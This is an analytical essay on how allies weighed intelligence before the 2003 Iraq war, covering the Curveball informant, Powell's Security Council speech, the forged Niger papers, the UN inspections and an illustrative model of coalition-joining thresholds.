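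One American met Curveball in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the result was inconclusive. The American noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. In April 2002, another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

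That autumn the CIA official who handled relations with the BND asked a BND representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the official's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that the BND would deny these doubts in public to avoid embarrassment. The official passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed Washington had other good sources on the subject. On 20 December the BND again refused access, but agreed that the Americans could use the information publicly if they protected the source.

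CIA officers had argued about Curveball the day before. One objected that the details analysts had confirmed proved only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have taken other details from published material. The analyst who knew his reports best defended him and won the argument. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify what he said.

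The official who had lunched with the BND's representative remembers warning both the CIA's deputy director and its director, George Tenet, about these doubts shortly before Powell's speech, but neither man remembers such a warning. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell. On 5 February Powell presented Curveball to the Security Council as an eyewitness and offered "firsthand descriptions" of the factories. The descriptions had reached him through the BND, Defense HUMINT and the CIA, and only the BND had questioned Curveball at length.

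After the invasion, American investigators found the supervisors, who said that Curveball had lost his job in 1995. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### Why one source can look like several

Powell told the Council that three other sources supported Curveball's story. Each had supplied a single report. One, an asylum seeker, later withdrew his. Another had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Defense HUMINT had warned in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. An official who knew about the warning attended the meetings at which Powell's staff checked the speech, but he did not realise that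 the passage he was reviewing came from the same man.

Allied services made Curveball's claims look even better supported. At a meeting in 2001, all the services that received his reports judged the core of them reliable, and a CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited the agreement of several foreign services as a reason to trust him. But these services were judging the same man's statements, so their agreement did not independently confirm that the factories existed.

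Counting one informant's report as several can cause a large error. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a claim is true, and an informant's report has a likelihood ratio of 4. That report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Reports from three independent informants of the same quality would raise them to 64 to 1, or over 98 percent. But if three allies are each passing on the same informant's report, the analyst should stay at 80 percent. An analyst who sees only three summaries, each attributed to "a sensitive source", cannot tell which calculation applies.

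Intelligence services have reasons for not letting allies identify or question their sources. CIA officers understood that if Curveball's identity came out, the Iraqi government would kill the family he had left behind. A leak also becomes more likely with each person who knows an informant's name. Services may have less admirable motives too. The BND did not want its own informant to embarrass it, and a service that lets others question a valuable source loses control of him.

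Summaries can also change the meaning of a report when it is passed on. In their October 2002 estimate, the American agencies stated that Saddam Hussein was "personally interested" in buying the aluminium tubes. They relied on one report from a foreign service that he was following the purchase closely. The report came from a meeting attended by two CIA officers, who disagreed about whether the foreign officer had attributed the interest to Saddam Hussein. The estimate did not mention their disagreement.

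The commission thought that the CIA should have pressed harder for access to Curveball, even if doing so considerably harmed its relations with the BND. That seems right, given how much depended on him. An ally that cannot meet an informant could still ask how many people supplied a set of reports and whether the same people are informing other services. The answers would have revealed most of the weakness of the case without revealing Curveball's name.

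### The disclosure dilemma

A government that wants to convince others has a harder problem than one that shares reports in private. The more evidence it reveals, the more persuasive it is likely to be, but the rival may also work out how the government obtained it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in an article of the same name (2019). A state may know that another is breaking the rules and want to prove it, but stay silent to protect an informant or a method of interception.

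Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease the dilemma if it can keep secrets. A government gives the body its evidence in confidence, and the body investigates and announces a conclusion without revealing how anyone got the first lead. They found that states gave the IAEA more intelligence after the agency got better at protecting what it received. The arrangement also gives influence to the states with the most intelligence, because they choose what the agency sees.

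Powell's speech to the Security Council shows the dilemma between giving others evidence to examine and protecting sources. He played an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell suggested that the commander feared someone might be listening. Playing the recording made his case more vivid, but it also revealed to the Iraqi army that the Americans could hear that channel. He gave the Council far less to examine on the mobile laboratories. CIA officers had circulated drafts of the speech partly to make sure it did not expose sources, and the Council could not question any of the four men he cited as sources.

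### What Powell showed and what he asserted

Powell mixed physical evidence, inference and unsupported statements so closely that listeners could easily confuse them. The table separates them for some of his main claims.

| Claim | What Powell showed | What the Council had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi officers were hiding banned items | Recordings of three conversations, with translations | What the items were |
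| Four bunkers at Taji held chemical weapons | Two satellite photographs | That a nearby truck and security post were sure signs of chemical weapons |
| Iraq made biological agents in lorries and railway wagons | Drawings based on informants' descriptions | The informants' honesty and access |
| Iraq could spray anthrax from aircraft | A film of an old test flight, which UN inspectors had obtained years earlier | That Iraq still had the spray tanks |
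| A missile brigade had hidden biological warheads among palm trees | Nothing | Unnamed sources |
| Saddam Hussein had authorised commanders to use chemical weapons | Nothing | Unnamed sources |

Even the recordings were ambiguous. In one, from 30 January, an officer at headquarters told a subordinate to clear out scrap and abandoned areas because inspectors were looking for forbidden ammunition. An army with a hidden stockpile might give that order, but so might one that had no stockpile and feared that an old shell would turn up in the scrap. Inspectors had found twelve empty chemical warheads two weeks earlier, and Iraq had promised to search for more. The officer also told his subordinate to destroy the message, which fits concealment better, but the recording does not show what there was to conceal.

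Powell's claims about Taji rested on a chain of inferences from photographs. He said that a decontamination truck and a special security post marked the bunkers as chemical stores. A later picture, taken the day the inspectors arrived, showed the same area without either. He told the Council that the inspectors had found nothing there, and suspected that someone had warned Iraq they were coming. He treated the empty bunkers as a sign of guilt, though finding shells in them would also have confirmed his case. The commission later blamed the errors about chemical weapons mainly on analysts relying too heavily on doubtful signs of this kind in satellite images.

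The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought some of the new material could be given to the inspectors, who might then investigate secret sites. It also thought verified findings could make UN members more willing to support force. Much of the biological section repeated what inspectors had established in the 1990s. The material on mobile laboratories was new, but the Endowment cautioned that the defectors might have exaggerated to prove their worth.

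The French and Russian foreign ministers responded similarly to Powell's presentation that day, and neither said he was wrong. According to the UN Security Council record, Igor Ivanov of Russia asked for the information to go to the inspectors immediately and said it showed why their work had to continue. Dominique de Villepin of France said Powell had presented information, indications and questions that the inspectors should assess.

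De Villepin then said there was evidence that Iraq could produce the nerve agent VX and mustard gas, and that it possibly held significant stocks of anthrax and botulinum toxin. He added that Iraq's lack of long-range missiles reduced the threat, and he wanted clarification about the tubes. This was a minister's speech and not an intelligence estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that France opposed the war because it thought Iraq had no such weapons. He proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors and kept force available as a last resort.

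Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, spoke of the threat from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction at the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* on 7 March 2003. He said that the members shared the goal of complete disarmament but differed on the strategy for achieving it.

### The inspectors as a rival source

Unlike any intelligence service, the inspectors could enter a building, take samples and ask the owner for his records. By early February more than a hundred were at work, making an average of 300 visits a month, according to de Villepin. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of which nobody had inspected before. In three weeks one of its teams drove about 2,000 kilometres with radiation detectors. Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that his inspectors could visit sites anywhere in Iraq without notice and had met far fewer difficulties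 than their predecessors in the 1990s.

UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix doubted that anyone could speak entirely freely inside Iraq.

The inspectors also followed up leads from national intelligence services. One led them to the home of an Iraqi nuclear scientist, where they found some 2,000 pages of documents, a few classified and related to the nuclear programme. Other leads came to nothing. Kelley writes that inspectors revisited sites that an Iraqi defector, Adnan al-Haideri, had linked to secret weapons work, and found them harmless. The IAEA checked buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had built or rebuilt since 1998, and saw no sign of nuclear activity in them. UNMOVIC looked for mobile plants at several sites and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing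 equipment. Ground-penetrating radar revealed no underground weapons facilities.

Blix said on 7 March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Powell had assured the Council that Washington was giving the inspectors all the relevant information it could. But Kelley says that American agencies that had supplied excellent leads in 1991 gave the inspectors much less this time than other governments did.

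The inspectors did find one clear violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq had declared the missile and insisted that its range was legal, but a panel of international experts calculated that it exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Blix set a deadline for destroying the missiles, and Iraq complied. By 7 March it had destroyed 34 of them under supervision, along with two warheads, a launcher and five engines. Powell had said in February that the missile broke the limit, so on this point the inspectors confirmed American intelligence.

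Inspectors contradicted the American evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme. Powell had admitted to the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes, but he found it odd that Iraq wanted them made so precisely if they were only for rockets. The IAEA obtained Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the staff. Iraqi engineers had copied the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987. The copies performed badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and successive committees changed the specifications. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq would have struggled to adapt them.

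In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract but believed an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss uranium in 1999.

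An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers about an alleged deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that the papers were genuine. The CIA's analysts did not obtain copies until months later, and continued to answer questions about the deal without mentioning those doubts. Britain had already published its own claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and Bush quoted it in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. Listeners could not tell whether the two governments had separate evidence.

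When the IAEA finally received the papers from the United States, it saw almost at once that they were forgeries. It compared them with real correspondence from Niger's government. The signatures were false and the letterheads were wrong. The document describing the agreement cited an outdated law and gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the papers were "not authentic". The CIA withdrew the three original reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

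ElBaradei concluded that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix could not be as definite about chemical and biological weapons. Many questions remained open, and he thought resolving the main ones would take months.

### Deception or progress

American and French officials heard these reports together in the Security Council. The Americans expected the inspectors to find little. Powell reminded the Council that inspectors had searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991 without finding a weapons programme, and that a defector had then exposed an enormous one. He said there were perhaps 18 lorries carrying biological factories, and asked how long it would take to find one of them without Iraq's help. He argued that the inspectors were not "detectives" and that Resolution 1441 required Iraq to come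 forward with its weapons.

France, Germany and Russia judged the inspections by whether Iraq was losing weapons and the inspectors were learning more. In mid-February, France's de Villepin said that his country did not think inspections had been taken to the end (UN News, 2003). Germany's Fischer said on 7 March that the destruction of Iraqi missiles proved peaceful disarmament was possible. Russia's Ivanov asked whether it was reasonable to stop when the inspectors were reporting progress, according to UN News.

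Each side could find support in Blix's report. He described a burst of Iraqi initiatives since the end of January, which pleased the French government. But he also said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as the immediate co-operation it had demanded. Both he and ElBaradei thought that outside pressure might explain Iraq's behaviour. An American official could infer from this that Iraq would stop co-operating once the troops went home, while a French official could infer that pressure was working and should continue without a war.

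The American reading was more reasonable for some weapons than for others. Failing to find eighteen lorries in a country the size of Iraq proved little, but a nuclear programme is much harder to hide. Iraqi concealment could account for searches that found nothing, but the IAEA had also explained why Iraq kept changing the specifications for the tubes and shown that someone had forged the uranium contract.

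Kelley doubts that the findings reached the people making the decisions. A contact at the American mission in Vienna told him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". He concludes that officials along the chain had learned which news their superiors welcomed. This is partly a guess, since Kelley was an inspector and could not see what happened inside those offices. But ElBaradei delivered his main findings to the Security Council in person, with Powell representing the United States, so poor communication cannot explain why Washington did not change course after that.

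### Intelligence co-operation after the refusals

Canadian officials had worried that the United States would share less intelligence with them if they disagreed with it. After Canada announced that it would not join the war, the United States did send it substantially less intelligence on Iraq, according to Alan Barnes's account for the NATO Association of Canada. The Americans reversed this several months later, as the faults in their own pre-war intelligence became more obvious. Barnes does not mention cuts in intelligence on other subjects.

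German and French intelligence services reportedly kept helping the United States while their governments campaigned against the Iraq war. In March 2006 RFE/RL summarised press reports that, about a month before the invasion, German agents in Baghdad had given the Americans details of Saddam Hussein's plan to defend the city. According to other reports, French intelligence had arranged for Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, to become a paid source for the CIA. Germany denied the first story and Sabri denied the second, so neither is certain. Anthony Cordesman, a former American intelligence analyst, told RFE/RL that such help would be normal, because governments can't collect all the intelligence they need alone and so keep sharing it during political quarrels.

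The BND's decision about Curveball is better documented. In December 2002 it let Washington use his story in public, and the story became one of the most alarming parts of the argument for a war that Germany refused to join. Sabri, by contrast, told the CIA that Saddam Hussein had no significant weapons programme, according to The New York Times.

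## When a difference in estimates becomes a refusal to join

Allies can share evidence, as Germany shared Curveball's story, and even believe it, without agreeing to act on it. A simple model shows when a difference between two estimates is enough to make one ally refuse to join. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established theory.

### The joining threshold

An ally has to decide whether to join an action against a rival. Its decision depends on six quantities:

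- p is the probability, in the ally's view, that the rival has the capability.
- L is the loss the ally expects if the rival has the capability and the danger stays.
- q is the chance that the action removes the danger.
- π measures how pivotal the ally is. It is 1 if the action cannot happen or succeed without the ally, and 0 if its partners would do just as well alone.
- A is the cost of letting the partner down.
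- K is the cost of joining.

The ally joins if

πpqL + A > K.

The expected loss if nobody acts is p times L. Multiplying by q gives the part of that loss the action would prevent, and multiplying by π gives the part that depends on this particular ally. By joining, the ally also avoids the cost A, but it has to pay K. Solving for p gives the joining threshold, the probability of possession above which the ally prefers joining to staying out:

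joining threshold = (K − A) / (πqL).

Let L be 100, q 0.8, K 30 and A 10. The threshold then depends on how pivotal the ally is.

| π | Joining threshold | What the ally does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Joins if it thinks possession more than 25 percent likely |
| 0.4 | 0.625 | Joins if it thinks possession more than 62.5 percent likely |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | Gains nothing by joining even if it is certain |
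| 0.1 | 2.5 | Stays out, since no probability can be that high |

If one ally puts the probability that a rival has a capability at 80 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, they may still make the same decision. Both join if they require a probability of at least 25 percent, and neither joins if they require 100 percent. They split only if their shared threshold lies between the two estimates, for example at 62.5 percent. A coalition can therefore survive a wide gap between two intelligence services' estimates but split over a gap of a few points.

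The quantities also correspond to the three questions, with p for possession, L for danger, and q and K for remedy. Northland and Southland, the hypothetical allies who agreed about the nerve gas, differed over L. If an attack would cost either of them 400, a one in four chance of attack makes Northland's L 100, and a one in a hundred chance makes Southland's L 4. Even with π at 1, Southland's threshold is 6.25, so no evidence about the gas could persuade it to join.

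### When the leader will act anyway

When a leader is determined to act and strong enough to do so alone, its allies' π falls towards zero. The term containing p then becomes very small, so an ally's decision depends mainly on whether A exceeds K. If it does, the ally joins whatever it believes about the rival; otherwise it can stay out even while fully accepting the leader's evidence.

South Korea seems to have sent troops to Iraq in 2004 for the sake of its alliance with the United States. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) report that President Roh Moo-hyun faced a backlash at home over the deployment. He believed that good relations with the Bush administration were essential to softening its policy towards North Korea and preventing a war on the peninsula. This reasoning did not depend on what weapons Iraq had, so the long list of governments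 that supported the invasion is poor evidence that they found the intelligence convincing.

Political scientists call the two extremes buck-passing and chain-ganging. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* defines buck-passing as avoiding a threat in the hope that others will deal with it, and chain-ganging as an alliance so tight that one member's decisions pull the rest into war. In the model, an ally passes the buck when π is small and K exceeds A, and is chained to its partner when A exceeds K. *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances* (Fang and Ramsay 2010) uses a more formal model and finds that the state that initiates an allied action bears a disproportionate share of the military burden, as one would expect if its partners know it will go ahead without them.

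A leader in this position gains little by producing more evidence. It would do better to raise A, by making clear that it will remember who helped, or to lower K, by asking for a public endorsement instead of troops. But an ally may be pivotal to one part of a plan and irrelevant to another. In March 2003, for example, France could block a Security Council resolution but could not stop the invasion of Iraq.

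### Trust in the sender

Much of what an ally believes about a rival comes from the partner that wants it to join. Suppose the partner reports that the rival has the capability, and that an honest partner would report this with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so an ally that trusts the partner and starts at even odds raises its estimate from 50 to 75 percent.

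Suppose the ally thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the partner would have made the report regardless of the facts. If the claim is true, the probability of hearing the report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95. If the claim is false, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.46, and the ally's estimate rises only to 59 percent. If the threshold for joining is 62.5 percent, the trusting ally joins and the suspicious one does not, even though they began with the same estimate and heard the same report.

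Repeated reports do little to persuade an ally that suspects its partner might say the same thing regardless of the evidence. Three independent reports from a trusted partner would raise an ally's confidence in a claim from 50 to 96 percent. With that suspicion, three reports raise it only to about 63 percent, and a fourth lowers it slightly, because a partner that never reports anything else starts to look like one that is not checking. The suspicion applies only to reports that suit the partner. If a government that wants war admits that a piece of evidence is weak, its allies can accept the admission without discounting it.

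In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender whose report leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies, even though it knows the exact value. A sender who wants stronger action than the receiver does would be tempted to exaggerate any precise figure, so the receiver would not believe one. Similarly, a detailed claim from an ally with a strong interest in war may carry no more weight than a vague one, unless its partner can check the details.

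Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. But he also described situations in which that person benefits from using the reputation to deceive. War is a likely example, since a government may care more about winning its allies' support for the war than about whether they believe its later reports. A good record on routine matters is therefore less reassuring when the stakes are unusually high.

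### When inspectors find nothing

Independent inspectors avoid the problem of trust, but their results can still divide allies who agree at first. The allies, like the two analysts in the earlier example, may disagree about how easily a search would find a real programme. Suppose both allies put the chance that the programme exists at 80 percent, and inspectors search for three months and find nothing. An ally that puts the monthly chance of detecting a real programme at 30 percent lowers its estimate to about 58 percent, while one that puts it at 5 percent stays near 77 percent.

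With a threshold of 62.5 percent, both allies would have joined before the inspections, but only one would join after them. The first ally's estimate falls below the threshold during the third month of empty searches. The second ally's would take eighteen months to do so, which gives it little reason to wait, while the first has strong reason to. The allies can therefore quarrel over how much longer inspectors should have because they disagree about how well inspectors can search.

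Inspections may also change the threshold. If the rival cannot easily build or use its weapons while inspectors are in the country, L falls. Halving L from 100 to 50 raises the threshold from 62.5 percent to 125 percent, so the ally stays out even if it is certain that the weapons exist.

### Splits over belief, trust and threshold

The model gives three different reasons for a refusal, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

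| Split over | What differs between the allies | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Their own estimates of p, which fall on either side of the threshold | Confidential estimates disagree; the refusing ally changes its position when inspectors or its own service find something |
| Trust | How much weight they give to the same partner's reports | The refusing ally doubts a claim from the partner but accepts it from an independent source; it asks for the original reports and changes its mind after seeing them |
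| Threshold | L, q, π, A or K | Confidential estimates agree; the refusal came before the evidence or continues after the ally accepts it; the ally's position changes with the cost, its role or the legal authority |

Public statements are weak evidence here because governments have reasons to present a disagreement over whether a danger justifies war as a disagreement over intelligence. Telling a partner that its proof is incomplete harms the alliance less than telling it that the danger it faces is not worth a war. Minutes and confidential estimates are more useful, particularly if officials wrote them before their government took a public position.

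Some behaviour fits more than one kind of split. An ally that asks for longer inspections may be unsure whether the weapons exist, or may think inspections are a better remedy than war. The split was over belief if the ally would join the attack once inspectors found the weapons, and over the threshold for war if it would instead ask the inspectors to destroy them and keep inspecting.

The causes can also overlap, and changing one at a time helps separate them. Suppose an ally puts the probability of possession at 50 percent and its partner puts it at 80. If the ally's threshold for joining is 62.5 percent, adopting the partner's estimate would bring it into the coalition, so the difference in estimates caused the split. If its threshold is 125 percent, it would stay out even if it were certain of possession. The two governments would still argue sincerely about the evidence, but settling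 the argument would not make the ally join.

### The alliance dilemma

The fears behind A are central to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's account of alliances. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes a choice between supporting an ally, which increases the risk of entrapment, and withholding support, which increases the risk of abandonment. Snyder thought this dilemma was more severe in a world of several great powers than in one divided between two. He believed NATO's members kept quarrelling during the Cold War in large part because the dilemma was weak. The United States needed Western Europe to contain the Soviet Union, so its allies had a low A in the model and could disagree with it without much fear that it would leave them.

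How A changed after the Soviet Union collapsed is less obvious. Peh and colleagues cite Stephen Walt's argument that the United States, as the only superpower, could choose among its partners, while weaker allies had no other superpower to turn to. That should have made it riskier for them to let Washington down. But an ally that no longer had a dangerous neighbour also had less need of American protection. I expect A rose most for countries like South Korea, which still faced a hostile army across its border.

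Charles Kupchan studied NATO's attempts to deal with security in the Persian Gulf after 1979 and compared several explanations of why allies co-operate. One was that they draw together as the external threat grows. Another was that they co-operate when the leader can compel its weaker partners to. In the model, the first explanation works through L and the second through A. Convincing intelligence of a greater threat should help to unite allies if the threat drives their co-operation, but should matter much less if they are responding to the leader's pressure.

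Snyder also observed that support can make an ally more aggressive, and that a state can restrain its ally by threatening not to fight for it. The basic formula misses this, because it counts only the good that the action does. Let C be the harm that the action would do to the ally whether or not it took part. The condition for joining becomes

π(pqL − C) + A > K.

If p is 0.8 and C is 70, then pqL is 64 and the bracket is negative. The ally now has a reason to refuse because it may be pivotal, in which case its refusal would stop the action.

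South Korea was in roughly this position in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's nuclear facilities. As Peh and colleagues recount, officials in Seoul came to fear an American overreaction or an all-out war. They opposed rapidly deploying American troops and evacuating American citizens, either of which might have provoked the North, and agreed to pay most of the cost of the settlement reached that year. Seoul's resistance made the military options harder to pursue, though a visit by former President Jimmy Carter, American awareness of the damage a war would do, and North Korea's calculations also mattered. South Korea could have resisted in this way without doubting what the Americans said about the nuclear programme.

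RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* notes that scholars have found no case in which an emboldened ally trapped the United States in a war. This is little evidence about the risk to weaker allies, which have fewer ways to restrain a partner. Entrapment may also be rare because governments take precautions against it, such as refusing to join a coalition.

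### Preventive war under uncertainty

Snyder's theory concerns relations between allies, while Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, asked why a state would attack a rival whose weapons programme it could not confirm. They argue that if a rival's military investments are fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it from making them, and peace holds. If the rival can hide them, it may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and present them as a fait accompli. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

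David Lake, a political scientist, replied to them on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. He said their argument implies that an attacker is more likely to start a war by mistake when it expects the war to be less costly and more effective, and when it is less certain about the programme. The joining model gives a similar result. For a leader acting alone, π is 1 and A is 0, so the threshold is K/(qL), or 37.5 percent with the earlier numbers. If the cost of the war falls from 30 to 10, the threshold falls to 12.5 percent, and a leader who attacks at that threshold will be wrong seven times out of eight.

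A follower might have the same L, q and K as the leader, with an A of 10 and a π of 0.25. At any estimate between 37.5 percent and certainty, the leader would then attack and the follower would stay out. The two agree about the rival's weapons, the danger, the cost of war and its chance of success, and differ only in how much their own participation matters.

Lake doubted that uncertainty explained the decision to invade Iraq. He argued that practically everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so they acted as if they had full information, although it was wrong. The agencies' high confidence about chemical and biological weapons fits his account better than their moderate confidence about the nuclear programme does, but political leaders may well have been surer than their analysts. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty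 favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders overstate how precise their information is. He expects this error to be most common when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience.

Lake's other objection matters more for coalitions. He thought the administration had badly misjudged the cost and effectiveness of the war, because it measured success by the removal of Saddam Hussein and did not account for the anarchy that might follow. In the model, the administration's q was too high and its K too low. An ally that expected a long and violent occupation could have accepted all the claims about the weapons and still have decided the war was not worth fighting. Intelligence disputes tend to focus on p, but governments also have to estimate q and K, and can be just as wrong about them.

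### Law, politics, bargaining and wishful estimates

*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* lists relative size, perceptions of threat, dependence on other allies, and domestic institutions as possible reasons states contribute to a coalition. The first three correspond to π, L and A. The model has no term for domestic politics, which Snyder also left out to keep his theory simple. K could include the votes a leader expects to lose, but that would treat a government as one person with one set of interests. A cabinet may agree on the threat but break up over whether to join the war, or a leader may have promised voters something before the evidence arrived.

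Law is also difficult to represent as a cost. A government that refuses to fight without the Security Council's authority is following a rule that holds whatever the values of p and L. A Council resolution could bring such a government into a coalition without changing its view of the rival.

The model also gives each ally only two options and the rival none. Real allies bargain over what they will contribute. Japan, which feared entrapment in the 1991 Gulf War, gave money but sent no combat troops. The rival can also make offers. William Spaniel, another contributor to the debate over Debs and Monteiro's article, argued that imperfect information could not explain the Iraq war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. Allies can also choose policies short of war, such as limited containment. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, limited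 containment makes a rising state's co-operative gestures more believable, because the state has less to gain by faking them. An ally that prefers containment may be rejecting war while supporting another kind of action.

The model's most damaging omission is that a government's beliefs depend partly on what it wants to do. In the model, an ally first estimates p and then compares it with its threshold. But a government that has already decided to stand by its partner may accept an ambiguous report as sufficient evidence, while one that has decided to stay out may demand more. Each government's estimate will then match its policy, and a difference in thresholds will look like a difference in estimates, even in confidential papers. The best protection against this mistake is to use estimates that officials recorded before their government chose a policy, or estimates that went against the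 policy, as those of Australia's DIO did.

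## Why France and Germany refused

France and Germany both stayed out of the war, but they decided at different times and on different terms. During an election campaign in the summer of 2002, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, ruled out taking part. The French president, Jacques Chirac, kept saying that France might accept force as a last resort. In January 2003 the British ambassador in Paris still thought Chirac might join if the inspectors found something big enough. The dispute over evidence could therefore have affected France's decision but not Germany's.

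### Germany's early refusal

Schröder was behind in the polls in August 2002 when he made opposition to an Iraq war a theme of his campaign. By September he was saying that German troops would not fight there even with a UN mandate. Germans voted on 22 September. Britain published its dossier two days later, the American agencies finished their National Intelligence Estimate in October, and Powell addressed the Security Council the following February. Most of this evidence did not exist when Schröder refused, so its failure to convince him cannot have been his reason. He already had the BND's alarming 2001 estimate.

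Bush thought Schröder had broken his word. James Harding of the Financial Times told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that Bush had left a private conversation believing Schröder would at least not stand in his way. In Outside the Beltway's *Diplomatic Debacle*, a commentator recalls senior politicians from both main German parties assuring him in July 2002 that Germany would support the United States, and accuses Schröder of switching in August to win votes. The commentator plainly despised Schröder, so his account of the motive deserves little weight, but the August date fits the public record.

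Schröder gave his own version in 2010, after Bush published his memoirs, saying he had promised support only if Iraq turned out to have sheltered al-Qaeda, as Afghanistan had. This account was convenient for him by then. If it is true, evidence that Iraq had links with terrorists, rather than hidden weapons, could have brought Germany into the war.

The election explains why Schröder spoke when he did and left himself so little room to retreat, but it explains less well why he held to his position after winning. On 21 January 2003 he told a rally in Goslar not to expect Germany to approve a resolution that legitimised war. He was campaigning for a state election at the time, but he did not change course after his party lost it badly.

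Joschka Fischer, his foreign minister, publicly expressed doubts about the evidence. At a security conference in Munich on 8 February, three days after Powell's speech, he told an audience that included Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, "I am not convinced." He added that he could not ask the German public to support a war for reasons he did not believe in. These remarks are weak evidence that the split was over belief, because the government had refused six months earlier and Fischer was talking about the reasons for war, which covered much more than the existence of weapons. He also doubted that war was the right remedy. As the inspections came to an end, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, he asked whether Iraq would be the first in a series of "disarmament wars".

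If inspectors had found a large store of nerve gas in February 2003, the Security Council might have authorised force, but German troops would probably still not have gone to Iraq. Schröder had already said they would stay at home even if the Council approved. A find might have changed Germany's vote, since Schröder's words at Goslar left him free to abstain, but Germany held only a temporary seat on the Council, without a veto. The Iraq Inquiry records that on 23 January Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, called the German position "increasingly fragile", though nothing in the following weeks bore this out. Still, if a discovery had changed France's position, Schröder would have found it harder to go on campaigning against the war at the UN.

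### What Chirac believed

French officials were not always sceptical about Iraq's weapons. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's former ambassador to the UN, recalled in his statement *Developments at the UN* that very senior French officials told the British in June 2001 that they believed Saddam Hussein was still developing his chemical and biological capabilities. In the February 2003 Time interview that Pollack quotes, Chirac referred to Iraq's "probable possession" of weapons of mass destruction, then said that the world was right to have decided to disarm the country.

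On 10 March Chirac told French television that Iraq probably had other weapons besides the missiles it was destroying. A few days later, when an interviewer asked whether he believed Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, he replied "I don't know" and added "we have no proof", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 8 to 20 March 2003*. The statements do not contradict each other, since he could think the weapons probable without having proof, but his emphasis had shifted in the direction that suited his policy.

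Chirac seems to have been more doubtful in private. John Holmes, the British ambassador, reported in January that Chirac did not believe there was anything "seriously incriminating" to find, and that many people in Paris agreed. The quoted words are Holmes's summary of Chirac's view. This view would be consistent with "probable possession" if Chirac expected only some leftovers from the 1980s.

He was more consistent about the danger. In the television interview he said that a country with Iraq's past was always dangerous in a sense, but "genuinely dangerous only if it has the capabilities to commit aggression". He argued that inspectors had destroyed more weapons between 1991 and 1998 than the Gulf War had, and had almost certainly eliminated nearly all of the nuclear programme. By contrast, he said, North Korea's nuclear weapons were "not hypothetical". On 18 March, after Bush's ultimatum,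 he said that regime change in Baghdad was desirable but that Iraq posed no immediate threat that could justify an immediate war. The Nation's *France, the United States & Iraq* similarly reports that the French did not consider a country weakened by defeat and seven years of inspections a "clear and present danger".

### The ambassador's forecast

Holmes wrote to David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, on 21 January 2003 about what might change French policy. He described three possible courses of events.

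| What happens in Iraq | What Holmes expected France to do |
|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein openly blocks the inspectors, with or without a major find | Probably vote for a second resolution and take part in military action |
| The inspectors find something big | Argue first for more inspections; probably vote for the resolution and take part if the find is convincing and the United States and Britain are clearly committed to war |
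| No major obstruction and no convincing find | Oppose a second resolution, try to avoid a veto, and stay out |

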